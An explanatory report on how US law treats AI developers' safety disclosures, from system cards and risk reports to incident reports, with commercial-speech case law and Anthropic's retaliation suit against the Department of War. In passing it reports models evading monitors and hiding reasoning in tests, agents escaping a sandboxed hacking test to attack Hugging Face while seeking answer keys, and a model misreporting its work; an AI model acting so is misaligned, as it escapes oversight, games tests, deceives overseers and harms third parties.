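# Legal protection for AI developers' safety disclosures, incident reports and publications on model behaviour

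## What do AI developers publish about safety, and what could legal protection mean?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models publish a good deal about the dangers of their products. They release test results with new models, set out rules for handling severe risks, and occasionally describe how a model got out of their control. This was at first voluntary, but three American states have since written parts of it into law. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, partly over allegedly misleading statements to the public.

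Whether the law protects such documents depends on who objects to them and how. A regulator can seek a fine over a false sentence, a customer can sue over the same sentence, and a legislature can order the company to add a new sentence. Different rules govern each case, and the same rule may apply differently to two sentences on one page.

### The documents

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tested abilities, failures and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. This means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In tests, Astra resisted hostile instructions hidden in outside content 99.79% of the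 time, up from 96.23%. The card also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and that it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors.

The term "Critical" is defined in a second kind of document, the safety framework, which sets out a developer's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Because of Astra's rating, the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet comply. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Sonnet 5 reports tests in the areas that policy specifies.

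Risk reports cover more than one model. Anthropic's February 2026 report assessed how far its AI systems pose catastrophic risk. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), a new edition appears every three to six months, and the August one is 186 pages long. Much of the content is judgment, which can change. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating covers roughly the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions where much is at stake.

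On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published an incident report on an attack by its own models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been taking a test of hacking skill in an isolated environment and found a way to reach the internet. Hugging Face, which had disclosed the intrusion five days earlier, later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, its investigators believe the agent was looking for the test's reference solutions instead of solving the assigned problem. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, and two outside research firms published their own reports the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

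Developers study how models tend to behave, apart from any one launch or accident. They publish some of these studies as separate papers and others inside longer documents, as OpenAI did when it included in the system card its study of whether people can still monitor Astra through its written reasoning. Developers also report on outsiders who misuse their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish accounts of fraud and hacking campaigns run with their chatbots. In these reports, unlike the others, the developer accuses someone else, who may sue. Executives also write about policy under their own names, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did in long essays during 2026.

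### What the law requires and what it leaves to choice

California was the first state to require some of these disclosures. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported consistently enough. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a framework, follow it, and release summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

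A system card can satisfy the California duty, but most of the content in a card like Astra's is voluntary. The statute requires every covered developer to publish details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and requires the largest to publish the risk summaries as well. It does not require developers to report resistance to hidden instructions or conduct towards teenagers, both of which OpenAI tested and reported.

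SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but it does not require them to tell the public. OpenAI's public post about Hugging Face was therefore voluntary under SB 53, as is most of a risk report. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited Anthropic with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information "that it did not have to disclose". SB 53 does not require separate behaviour studies, misuse reports or policy essays.

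The material that companies publish voluntarily matters for the legal question because they can stop publishing it. If candour leads to lawsuits, a company's cheapest response is to publish only what the law requires.

### Protection from whom?

People who say that the law should protect safety publications may mean any of four things.

Legal protection may mean protection from government fines, injunctions or prosecution for what a developer has said. California's suit against OpenAI shows that publishing an account of an incident does not by itself prevent a state from suing. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI chiefly of unsafe testing, under public-nuisance and unfair-competition law. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges misleading statements to consumers. According to IBTimes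 UK, the state says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, while telling investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these claims. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit singled it out.

Protection can also mean freedom from being forced to speak, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution covers. In the best-known ruling on this principle, the Supreme Court held in 1943 that schools could not make children salute the flag. Congressional Digest's *Regulating Commercial Speech* (2026) quotes the Court's description of the principle as a "fixed star in our constitutional constellation". Companies can invoke the right too, so a law that orders a developer to publish a framework can be challenged as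 unconstitutional.

Third, legal protection could limit private lawsuits and the use of a developer's documents as evidence. Customers, investors and injured people may sue over a statement they say misled them. They may also use a true statement against the developer, since a card that lists a failure can help prove that the developer knew about it. Legislatures can reduce either risk, for example with a safe harbor, a rule that shields a person from liability if stated conditions are met.

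The Constitution helps only indirectly here, because the First Amendment binds the government and not private parties. An investor who sells shares over an alarming risk report, or a customer who cancels a contract, does not violate it. But the First Amendment can limit a private lawsuit, because the plaintiff asks a government court to enforce a law. The Supreme Court held this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), where it limited the libel law under which an Alabama city official had sued the newspaper.

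The fourth meaning is protection against an employer's retaliation, which belongs to the employee, while a company can claim the other three. A private company that dismisses an engineer for talking to a regulator does not breach the First Amendment, so the engineer needs a statute such as SB 53. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that developers may not adopt rules that stop covered employees from disclosing information when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company endangers public health or safety, or has broken the act. The company's protection and the employee's can conflict, because the employee with the most to report may be the one who knows that the system card is wrong.

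### How closely courts look

When someone challenges a law that restricts or compels speech, a judge asks how good the government's reason is and how well the law fits it. The level of review determines how good the reason must be and how close the fit. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech based on its content. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town allowed political signs to be larger and stay up longer than signs giving directions to a church service. The town said the rules protected its appearance and road safety. The Supreme Court struck them down because political signs can be as ugly or distracting as directional signs.

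Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes or closely concerns a sale. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). In December 1973, New York's regulator, worried about fuel supplies, had ordered electric utilities to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The Court first asked whether the advertising was lawful and not misleading, since misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. It then asked whether the state's interest was substantial, whether the ban directly advanced that interest, and whether the ban went further than necessary. The Court found that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban advanced it, but struck down the ban because it also prohibited advertising for electrical services that would have saved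 energy.

Zauderer review, the most lenient of the three, covers laws that require a business to disclose facts about what it sells. It is named after an Ohio lawyer whose case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1985. He had advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and told them they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court struck down most of Ohio's limits on his advertising but let the state require him to disclose that clients might owe those costs. A required disclosure passes if it is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that get this review survive it.

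Some laws that affect speech are not subject to any of the three tests. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that a law properly described as regulating conduct may need only a rational basis, though courts find it hard to separate conduct from speech. On that view, requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities would raise few constitutional problems, but requiring them to publish the results would raise more.

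The label "commercial" thus strongly influences the outcome before a judge has weighed any evidence about the law itself. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a California statute that required social media companies to report how they moderate hate speech, misinformation and similar content. A trial judge allowed it under Zauderer, but in 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states decided that the required reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. In a Texas case, the appeals court treated app stores as engaged solely in commercial speech and let a state law regulating them take effect while the case went on. The Supreme Court declined in one sentence to intervene in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that had backed the challengers, called the classification a threat to "vast amounts of fully protected speech" in *Computer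 & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026).

In *Central Hudson*, the Court gave two reasons for protecting commercial speech less than other speech. Sellers know their products well and can check what they say, and because advertising is profitable, regulation is unlikely to deter it. The first reason fits a system card fairly well, since nobody knows a model better than its developer. The second fits badly, because a company has much less reason to keep volunteering its failures than to keep advertising.

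### Five sentences from one system card

The difficulty is easiest to see in a small, invented example. Suppose a developer releases a model with this system card:

> In 12 of 400 test runs the model gave a false account of its work. We judge the risk of catastrophic harm to be low. We will not release a model above this threshold without these safeguards. This is our most reliable model yet. Governments should require outside testing.

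The opening sentence gives a measurement, which someone with the records can check. Twelve in 400 is 3%, but given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7% to 5.2%. An honest measurement can also be wrong. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had run the earlier evaluations with a faulty configuration. Even a correct figure doesn't always describe everyday use. OpenAI warns that some of its safety tests consist of deliberately hard cases.

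"We judge the risk of catastrophic harm to be low" is a judgment that no number of test runs can settle, and competent people can disagree about such judgments even after seeing the same material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished information when it examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim, which is far from showing that Anthropic did not believe it.

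The promise about safeguards concerns future conduct. A developer can make it sincerely and break it a year later, and that calls for different legal treatment from a promise that was insincere when published. Under SB 53, the state can now require the largest developers to keep promises of this kind in their published frameworks.

The invented card's sales claim is "our most reliable model yet", and real cards make similar claims. OpenAI opened the safety overview in Astra's card by calling Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 begins in much the same way. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card puts "our most capable Sonnet-class model" in the same paragraph as its finding of very low alignment risk. In the invented card, the sales claim also relies on the measurement. A model that misreports its work in 3% of test runs may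 well be the developer's most reliable yet, but a buyer who reads only the sales claim will expect something better.

The last sentence is a policy view. It offers nothing for sale, it is addressed to governments, and no test could prove it false. If the developer's chief executive had published it in a newspaper, a law punishing it would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail. It is less certain that the sentence keeps that protection in a document that accompanies a product.

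## Is a system card commercial speech?

When a number in a system card is commercial speech, a state may penalise the developer for publishing it if it is false or misleading, even if the developer believed it. Otherwise, the First Amendment usually requires some proof of fault, because people who fear liability for every error tend to say less.

The Supreme Court has never settled on one definition of commercial speech. The narrowest covers speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, such as a price list. In *Central Hudson* the Court described it as speech related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience, and three years later it looked at a combination of features instead. Goldstein (2003), in *Nike v. Kasky and the Definition of "Commercial Speech"*, called the Court's tests inconsistent. Goldstein, who had represented Nike in a dispute that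 depended on the definition, wanted a narrow one. The Court has also treated as commercial some statements that don't themselves propose a sale, including the alcohol content on a beer label and an accountancy qualification on a lawyer's letterhead.

The AI developer xAI has already argued for the narrowest reading of commercial speech. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which backed drug makers challenging an Oregon price-disclosure law, it told the Supreme Court that neither a mention of a product nor a financial motive makes speech commercial. On that view, hardly anything in a system card would be commercial speech. xAI had its own stake in the answer, since a federal trial judge had just classed California's required training-data disclosures for AI developers as commercial speech.

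That ruling concerned what a state may order a company to reveal, so it does little to settle whether a card that a company chooses to write is commercial speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, addresses a more distant question, arguing that the First Amendment protects the text that AI models produce, partly because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. Even if that is right, a developer's statement about how often its model misreports its work is the company's own speech about something it sells, and a court would have to decide on ordinary principles whether it is commercial speech.

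### The Bolger factors

The principles for deciding whether a document is commercial speech come mainly from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp* (1983). Youngs made contraceptives and wanted to mail the public unsolicited pamphlets that promoted its products but also discussed venereal disease and family planning. A federal law prohibited mailing unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives. The Court held that the pamphlets were commercial speech, even though they discussed important public issues, for three reasons taken together: Youngs conceded that they were advertisements, they referred to specific products, and Youngs had an economic motive for mailing them. Youngs still won, because the Constitution gives commercial speech some protection and the ban kept truthful information from parents while doing little to protect children.

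The Court said that none of the three features was enough alone to make speech commercial, and it declined to say that all three were necessary. This leaves a lot of room to argue about whether the invented system card in the previous section is commercial speech.

A system card's format counts against treating any of the five sentences as commercial speech. A card is usually a long technical report that includes test conditions and failures an advertisement would leave out. Format is a weak defence in California, though, where the state's highest court once found that a lawyer's mailings to potential clients were commercial because they had the other two features.

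The sentences differ in whether they refer to a product. Those about false accounts in 12 of 400 test runs, the low risk of catastrophic harm and "our most reliable model yet" all describe a model that customers can pay to use. The promise about safeguards describes how the company will decide on future releases, which is more about the business than a product. The call for governments to require outside testing mentions no product.

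Economic motive is the hardest feature to apply, because a company can be said to have one for nearly everything it publishes. The reliability claim plainly has one. The developer's count of false accounts is unlikely to attract customers, although a reputation for candour may be worth something to a company that sells to banks and hospitals. The risk judgment and the promise reassure buyers, but also regulators and the developer's own staff. Even the policy view might have an economic motive, if compulsory testing would burden smaller rivals more than the developer, but that alone would not make it commercial speech.

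On these factors, the reliability claim is almost certainly commercial speech and the policy view almost certainly is not. The measurement, the judgment and the promise are harder to classify. Each refers to the developer's products or business, and the developer arguably has an economic motive for publishing it, but none appears in an advertisement.

### A sales claim inside a research report

The Supreme Court has given mixed speech a single classification only when its commercial and noncommercial parts could not be separated. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past collections had reached the charities. The Court held that even if some of a fundraiser's speech was commercial, it lost that character when it was "inextricably intertwined" with the charity's appeal, so the whole appeal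 received full protection.

A year later, in *Board of Trustees v. Fox*, the Court made clear how rarely this happens. A company sold housewares at parties in student rooms at the State University of New York, and the parties included talks on home economics. The Court found that nothing required the company to combine the talks with the sales. In *Riley*, by contrast, state law required the supposedly commercial part.

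No law requires a developer to put "our most reliable model yet" next to its test results, and it could delete the sentence without changing the findings the card reports. The sales claim therefore remains commercial speech however much research surrounds it. A court can consider the challenged statement by itself, so one promotional line does not turn the rest of the card into an advertisement.

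The risk judgment is harder to separate into commercial and noncommercial speech. Buyers want to know whether a powerful model could cause a catastrophe, and that question is also one of the main public arguments about AI. A developer cannot easily contribute to that argument without describing its own models. The California Supreme Court split four to three over a very similar difficulty in *Kasky v. Nike*, which concerned Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its products.

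### Kasky v. Nike

From October 1996, television and newspaper reports alleged that the Asian factories making Nike's products underpaid their workers, forced them to work illegal overtime, and exposed them to abuse and toxic chemicals. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said that the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage, received free meals and health care, and were protected from physical and sexual abuse. Nike also hired Andrew Young, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, to investigate the factories. Young found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions, and Nike publicised his report in full-page newspaper advertisements.

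Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued in 1998 under the state's unfair-competition and false-advertising laws. Those laws then allowed anyone to sue on the public's behalf. Goldstein points out that Kasky did not claim to have bought shoes because of the statements, and did not accuse Nike of lying knowingly, only of negligence. Kasky wanted Nike to hand back money it had made through the statements and to run a court-approved campaign correcting them. (California voters ended suits of this kind in 2004, when they required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The attorney general does not have to show any such loss.)

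Two courts dismissed the case on free-speech grounds. The California Supreme Court's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002) revived it. For laws against false advertising, the majority wrote, a court should consider three elements:

- The speaker is probably a business, or someone acting for one.
- The intended audience is probably made up of actual or potential customers, or of people such as reporters and reviewers who may influence them.
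- The content consists of factual statements about the speaker's own products, services or business operations, made to promote sales.

Nike was a commercial speaker because it sold shoes. The athletic departments that received its letters were major buyers of shoes. For the press releases, the majority relied on Kasky's allegation that Nike meant them to reach customers, and on a letter to a newspaper editor in which Nike's communications director encouraged holiday shoppers to remember the company's leadership on factory conditions. Wages and hours were facts about Nike's own operations that Nike could check. The result was the same even though Nike was answering critics in a public controversy.

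The majority also said that Nike's opinions on globalisation, or on how far American companies should be responsible for foreign factories, remained fully protected. It did not decide whether any of Nike's statements were false, or how its test would apply if one of the elements was only partly present.

A developer's incident report fits this test about as well as Nike's letters did. When OpenAI described its models' attack on Hugging Face, it had paying customers and was stating facts about its own operations while the public and the press were watching. The disputable point is whether it published those facts to protect its sales. A judge must assume at the start of a lawsuit that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, as the California court did, so a developer could spend a long time in litigation before anyone tested that point.

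The majority's test fits a system card less closely, because it concerns speech meant mainly for buyers and those who influence them, and a system card is also meant for researchers and regulators. But business customers read these documents too, as do the reporters and reviewers whom the majority expressly included. If the audience is commercial enough, the measurement and the reliability claim easily qualify as commercial speech. The promise about safeguards probably does too, at least where it describes a policy the developer says it already follows. The risk judgment is doubtful, because the majority spoke of factual claims that the speaker can readily verify, and a developer cannot verify the probability of a catastrophe the way Nike could check a payslip.

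### The dissents, and a dismissal in Washington

Justice Ming Chin, joined by Justice Marvin Baxter, objected that the ruling handicapped one side of a debate. Nike's critics could call its factories sweatshops with full constitutional protection, while Nike risked a lawsuit over any factual slip in its reply. Similarly, an advocacy group that wrongly says an AI model is dangerous could have far more protection than a developer that wrongly says it is not. The majority answered with the same two points as *Central Hudson*, the seller's knowledge and its profit motive.

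Justice Janice Rogers Brown thought the commercial and public parts of Nike's statements were inseparable because Nike's labour practices were themselves the public issue. She also thought the majority's test had no natural limit. A company's reputation is part of what it sells, so nearly anything it says in public could count as promotion, perhaps even a chief executive's essay on AI policy.

Brown went on to propose that the US Supreme Court create an intermediate class for speech that closely mixes commercial and public matters, with liability only if the speaker was at fault. But Brown suggested that states could still ban every false statement about a product's efficacy, quality, value or safety, even where the product had become a public issue. The proposal would have helped Nike, whose statements were about factories. A developer explaining how it handled a security breach would be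 in much the same position, but one that misreported how often its model deceives users would not, because that is a fact about the product's quality and safety. Even this proposal, from a judge who sided with Nike, would thus have left much of a system card open to liability without fault.

The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed the case in June 2003, after oral argument, as "improvidently granted". Justice John Paul Stevens, who supported the dismissal along with Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, described the statements as a blend of commercial speech, noncommercial speech and public debate. Justices Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, who wanted to decide the case, also called the statements mixed. Goldstein counts these five justices as a majority against the California ruling, but their opinions are not a holding. According to the First Amendment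 Encyclopedia's *Nike v. Kasky*, the parties later settled without a ruling on the constitutional issues.

Goldstein predicted that the Supreme Court would inevitably overturn the California decision, but it survived. Go Syfert's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc*, an automated index of citations, lists California cases that were still relying on it in 2025. Courts in other states need not follow the decision, but that helps AI developers only a little, since several of the largest have their headquarters in California and all of them have customers there.

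### Scientific articles and sales brochures

System cards resemble scientific papers more than Nike's press releases did. Two federal appeals courts have considered a company's use of science against a competitor, both in cases under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets businesses sue over false advertising.

The Second Circuit's *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013) concerned surfactants, which doctors give premature babies to keep their lungs working. Chiesi, which made a surfactant called Curosurf, paid for a database comparing the available products and hired doctors to present the findings. In 2011 those doctors and a colleague published an article in the *Journal of Perinatology* that associated a rival product, ONY's Infasurf, with a 49.6% greater likelihood of death than Curosurf. Chiesi and its distributor, Cornerstone, paid to make the article free to read, issued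 a press release and used the findings in promotional material.

ONY sued, alleging that the authors had left out data on how long babies stayed in hospital, which would have shown that the Curosurf babies were healthier to begin with. Some of the authors had presented those data at a conference four years earlier. ONY also complained that two of the authors held editorial positions at the journal, and that one of the two referees had opposed publication.

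The court dismissed the case. The judges reasoned that scientific conclusions can in principle be true or false, but scientists treat them as tentative, and other experts are better placed than a court to correct them. For legal purposes, conclusions on a disputed scientific question are therefore closer to opinion. They are protected only if the article's data are not fraudulent, its authors accurately describe their data and methods, and the scientific disagreement is genuine. The judges added that companies may distribute excerpts from such an article as long as the excerpts do not mislead readers about its conclusions.

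The court knew that a seller had paid for the research and protected the article anyway. The authors had disclosed Chiesi's sponsorship and their consulting work for the company.

Eastman Chemical's case had the opposite outcome. Eastman makes Tritan, a plastic that it sold for baby bottles and food containers after consumers became worried about the chemical BPA. PlastiPure, a competitor, and CertiChem, a related testing company, claimed that Tritan could release chemicals that act like oestrogen. They had scientific research supporting the claim, which PlastiPure summarised in a sales brochure. Eastman sued in 2012 and won a jury verdict in 2013. The trial judge ordered the companies to stop making such claims about Tritan in connection with advertising or sales, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the order in 2014.

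PlastiPure had relied on the surfactant ruling. According to Tushnet's *scientific claims in ordinary ads aren't protected opinion* (2014), the Fifth Circuit rejected the defence because the Lanham Act bans false commercial speech "even when that speech makes scientific claims". The court distinguished the brochure from the research, finding that publishing the underlying study would be protected, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *When Scientific Research Becomes False Advertising* (2015). After the ruling, PlastiPure's chief executive told MPR News that the company no longer talked about Tritan or Eastman "in a commercial context" (*Court battle reveals shift In debate over plastic safety*, 2015).

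### Where a system card falls

A separate paper on model behaviour that explains its methods and admits its limits closely resembles the surfactant article. A system card resembles it less. The developer publishes it without peer review, and outsiders often cannot repeat the tests because they lack the internal versions of the model or the test material. The Second Circuit trusted scientists to correct each other's mistakes, and that trust is harder to justify when most of them cannot see the evidence.

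Still, the Second Circuit's reasoning fits the invented card's risk judgment fairly well. Experts disagree about catastrophic risk, and courts are poorly equipped to settle the disagreement. If the card describes its tests accurately, "we judge the risk to be low" is the sort of conclusion the court left to other scientists. The 12 false accounts in 400 runs are different because they are the data behind that conclusion. A developer that fabricated the figure could not rely on the ruling. If the figure was an honest mistake, like OpenAI's first HealthBench scores for Astra, the ruling's help is less certain, because the court's reasoning applies to accurately described data and methods.

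Releasing the card on the same day as the model is some evidence that the card is commercial speech. It suggests that the developer expected buyers to read it, which is relevant to motive under *Bolger* and to audience under *Kasky*. But there is also a safety reason for the timing, since people need warnings before they start using a product. None of these rulings makes the release date decisive. Anthropic's periodic risk reports, which are not tied to a launch, are easier to distinguish from sales material.

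Using a fully protected publication in marketing can be commercial speech. Brown's dissent in the Nike case describes an example from 1994, *Gordon & Breach v. American Institute of Physics*. A nonprofit publisher had printed articles that ranked its own journals as cheaper and more important than those of commercial rivals, much as an AI developer might publish a benchmark on which its own model wins. A federal judge in New York held that the articles, press releases and letters to editors were fully protected, but that giving advance copies to potential customers and repeatedly telling them the conclusions was commercial speech.

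Suppose the developer tells hospitals on its sales page that "tests show our model is truthful 97% of the time". The card does not support that claim, because its tests counted false accounts of the model's own work, not its truthfulness in general. Neither appeals court would be likely to protect the claim. If the page instead repeated the card's sentence about 12 runs in 400 word for word, the Second Circuit's rule on faithful excerpts would help the developer, provided the card met the court's other conditions. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, the developer would still be liable if the figure proved false. In either case the card itself would keep whatever protection it had before, but a developer that regularly sends its cards to customers makes it easier for a plaintiff to argue that it wrote them to sell the model.

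## Can the government punish a developer for what it says about AI safety?

A government that dislikes a developer's views on safety can hurt the company without regulating its speech, for example by refusing to buy from it and telling others to do the same. The First Amendment forbids this when it is done in retaliation for protected speech. In 2026, Anthropic accused the Trump administration of such retaliation in two federal courts. A trial judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled against it in September. On free speech, the judges disagreed mainly about why the government had acted.

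### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

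In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. He said the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes. System cards draw on the same kind of knowledge.

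Both sides also argued in public. On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum that rejected "utopian idealism" and ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. The same month, Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on 12 February he gave an interview on the subject to *The New York Times*.

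Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military and other federal work. Hegseth warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would mean treating the company as essential to national security. On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

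The next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that Anthropic had shown "arrogance and betrayal", directed his department to make the designation, and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

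Michael wrote a four-page justification afterwards, dated 2 March, and on 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, lets the Secretary exclude risky suppliers from the military's national security systems. The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. Lawfare explains that a company excluded under FASCSA has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on 9 March, one in the D.C. Circuit and one in the federal trial court in San Francisco.

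### The retaliation test

Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case on 27 August without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show three things:

1. It had engaged in activity that the Constitution protects.
2. The government's actions would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in what the government did.

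The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not merely that it could have.

The government argued that there was no protected activity because the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin disagreed, relying on three Supreme Court cases. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the father of a Marine killed in Iraq had sued members of a church who picketed near the funeral with signs condemning the military and homosexuality. The Court ruled for the church members because their signs addressed matters of public concern, and such speech "occupies the highest rung of the hierarchy of First Amendment values". In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court held that what a union says when bargaining with a state can also be of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that a New York regulator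 had pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy. The Court let the claim go ahead, rejecting the argument that the regulator had dealt only with business relationships, not expression.

Lin concluded that Anthropic engaged in protected speech when it told the department, privately and publicly, what its limits were and why. It was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI, an issue she considered much broader than the terms of a single contract.

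The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary speaker. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood. In April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, that court described Anthropic's interests as primarily financial and said the company had not shown that its speech was chilled during the litigation. These findings are compatible because the retaliation test is whether the measures would deter a speaker of ordinary firmness, and Anthropic may have been harder to deter.

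Lin drew most of her evidence of motive from the government's statements. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Michael cited the contract terms in his justification, but he also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The President and Hegseth announced the measures the day after Amodei's public statement and before the department had made the findings that section 3252 requires. Lin thought this sequence made little sense except as a quick attempt to make a public example of a critic.

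The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted the two limits for two years while praising Claude, and the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter future models whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the clause would not have removed that fear.

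This reasoning is weakest on the meeting of 24 February, when Hegseth threatened the designation. That was two days before Amodei's statement, and Hegseth tied the threat to the contract clause. Amodei's essay and interview and news reports of the dispute had already appeared, so the sequence does not rule out retaliation. But the department may simply have been carrying out a threat it had made in a negotiation.

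### Pickering, and why Lin set it aside

The government has more freedom to respond to the speech of people who work for it. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board dismissed a teacher for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher, but held that courts should weigh an employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest, as an employer, in running its services efficiently. In 1996 the Court extended this balancing to independent contractors, in the case of a Kansas trash hauler who had criticised the county officials he worked for.

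Lin held that the *Pickering* test did not apply to Anthropic. The test covers decisions such as ending a contract or refusing to award one. The government had barred Anthropic permanently from all federal work and told private companies not to deal with it, even on matters unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the order to private companies. Lin also reasoned that making a public example of a company is meant to influence other companies, which a government does as a sovereign and not as a customer.

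She then applied *Pickering* anyway and reached the same result. Anthropic had spoken on a matter of public concern, so the government needed legitimate interests that outweighed the company's right to speak. National security could be such an interest, but the measures went far beyond what was needed to address any risk that Anthropic might tamper with a model. The government's conduct also cast doubt on its stated fears. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, its lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

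Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to the ruling on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

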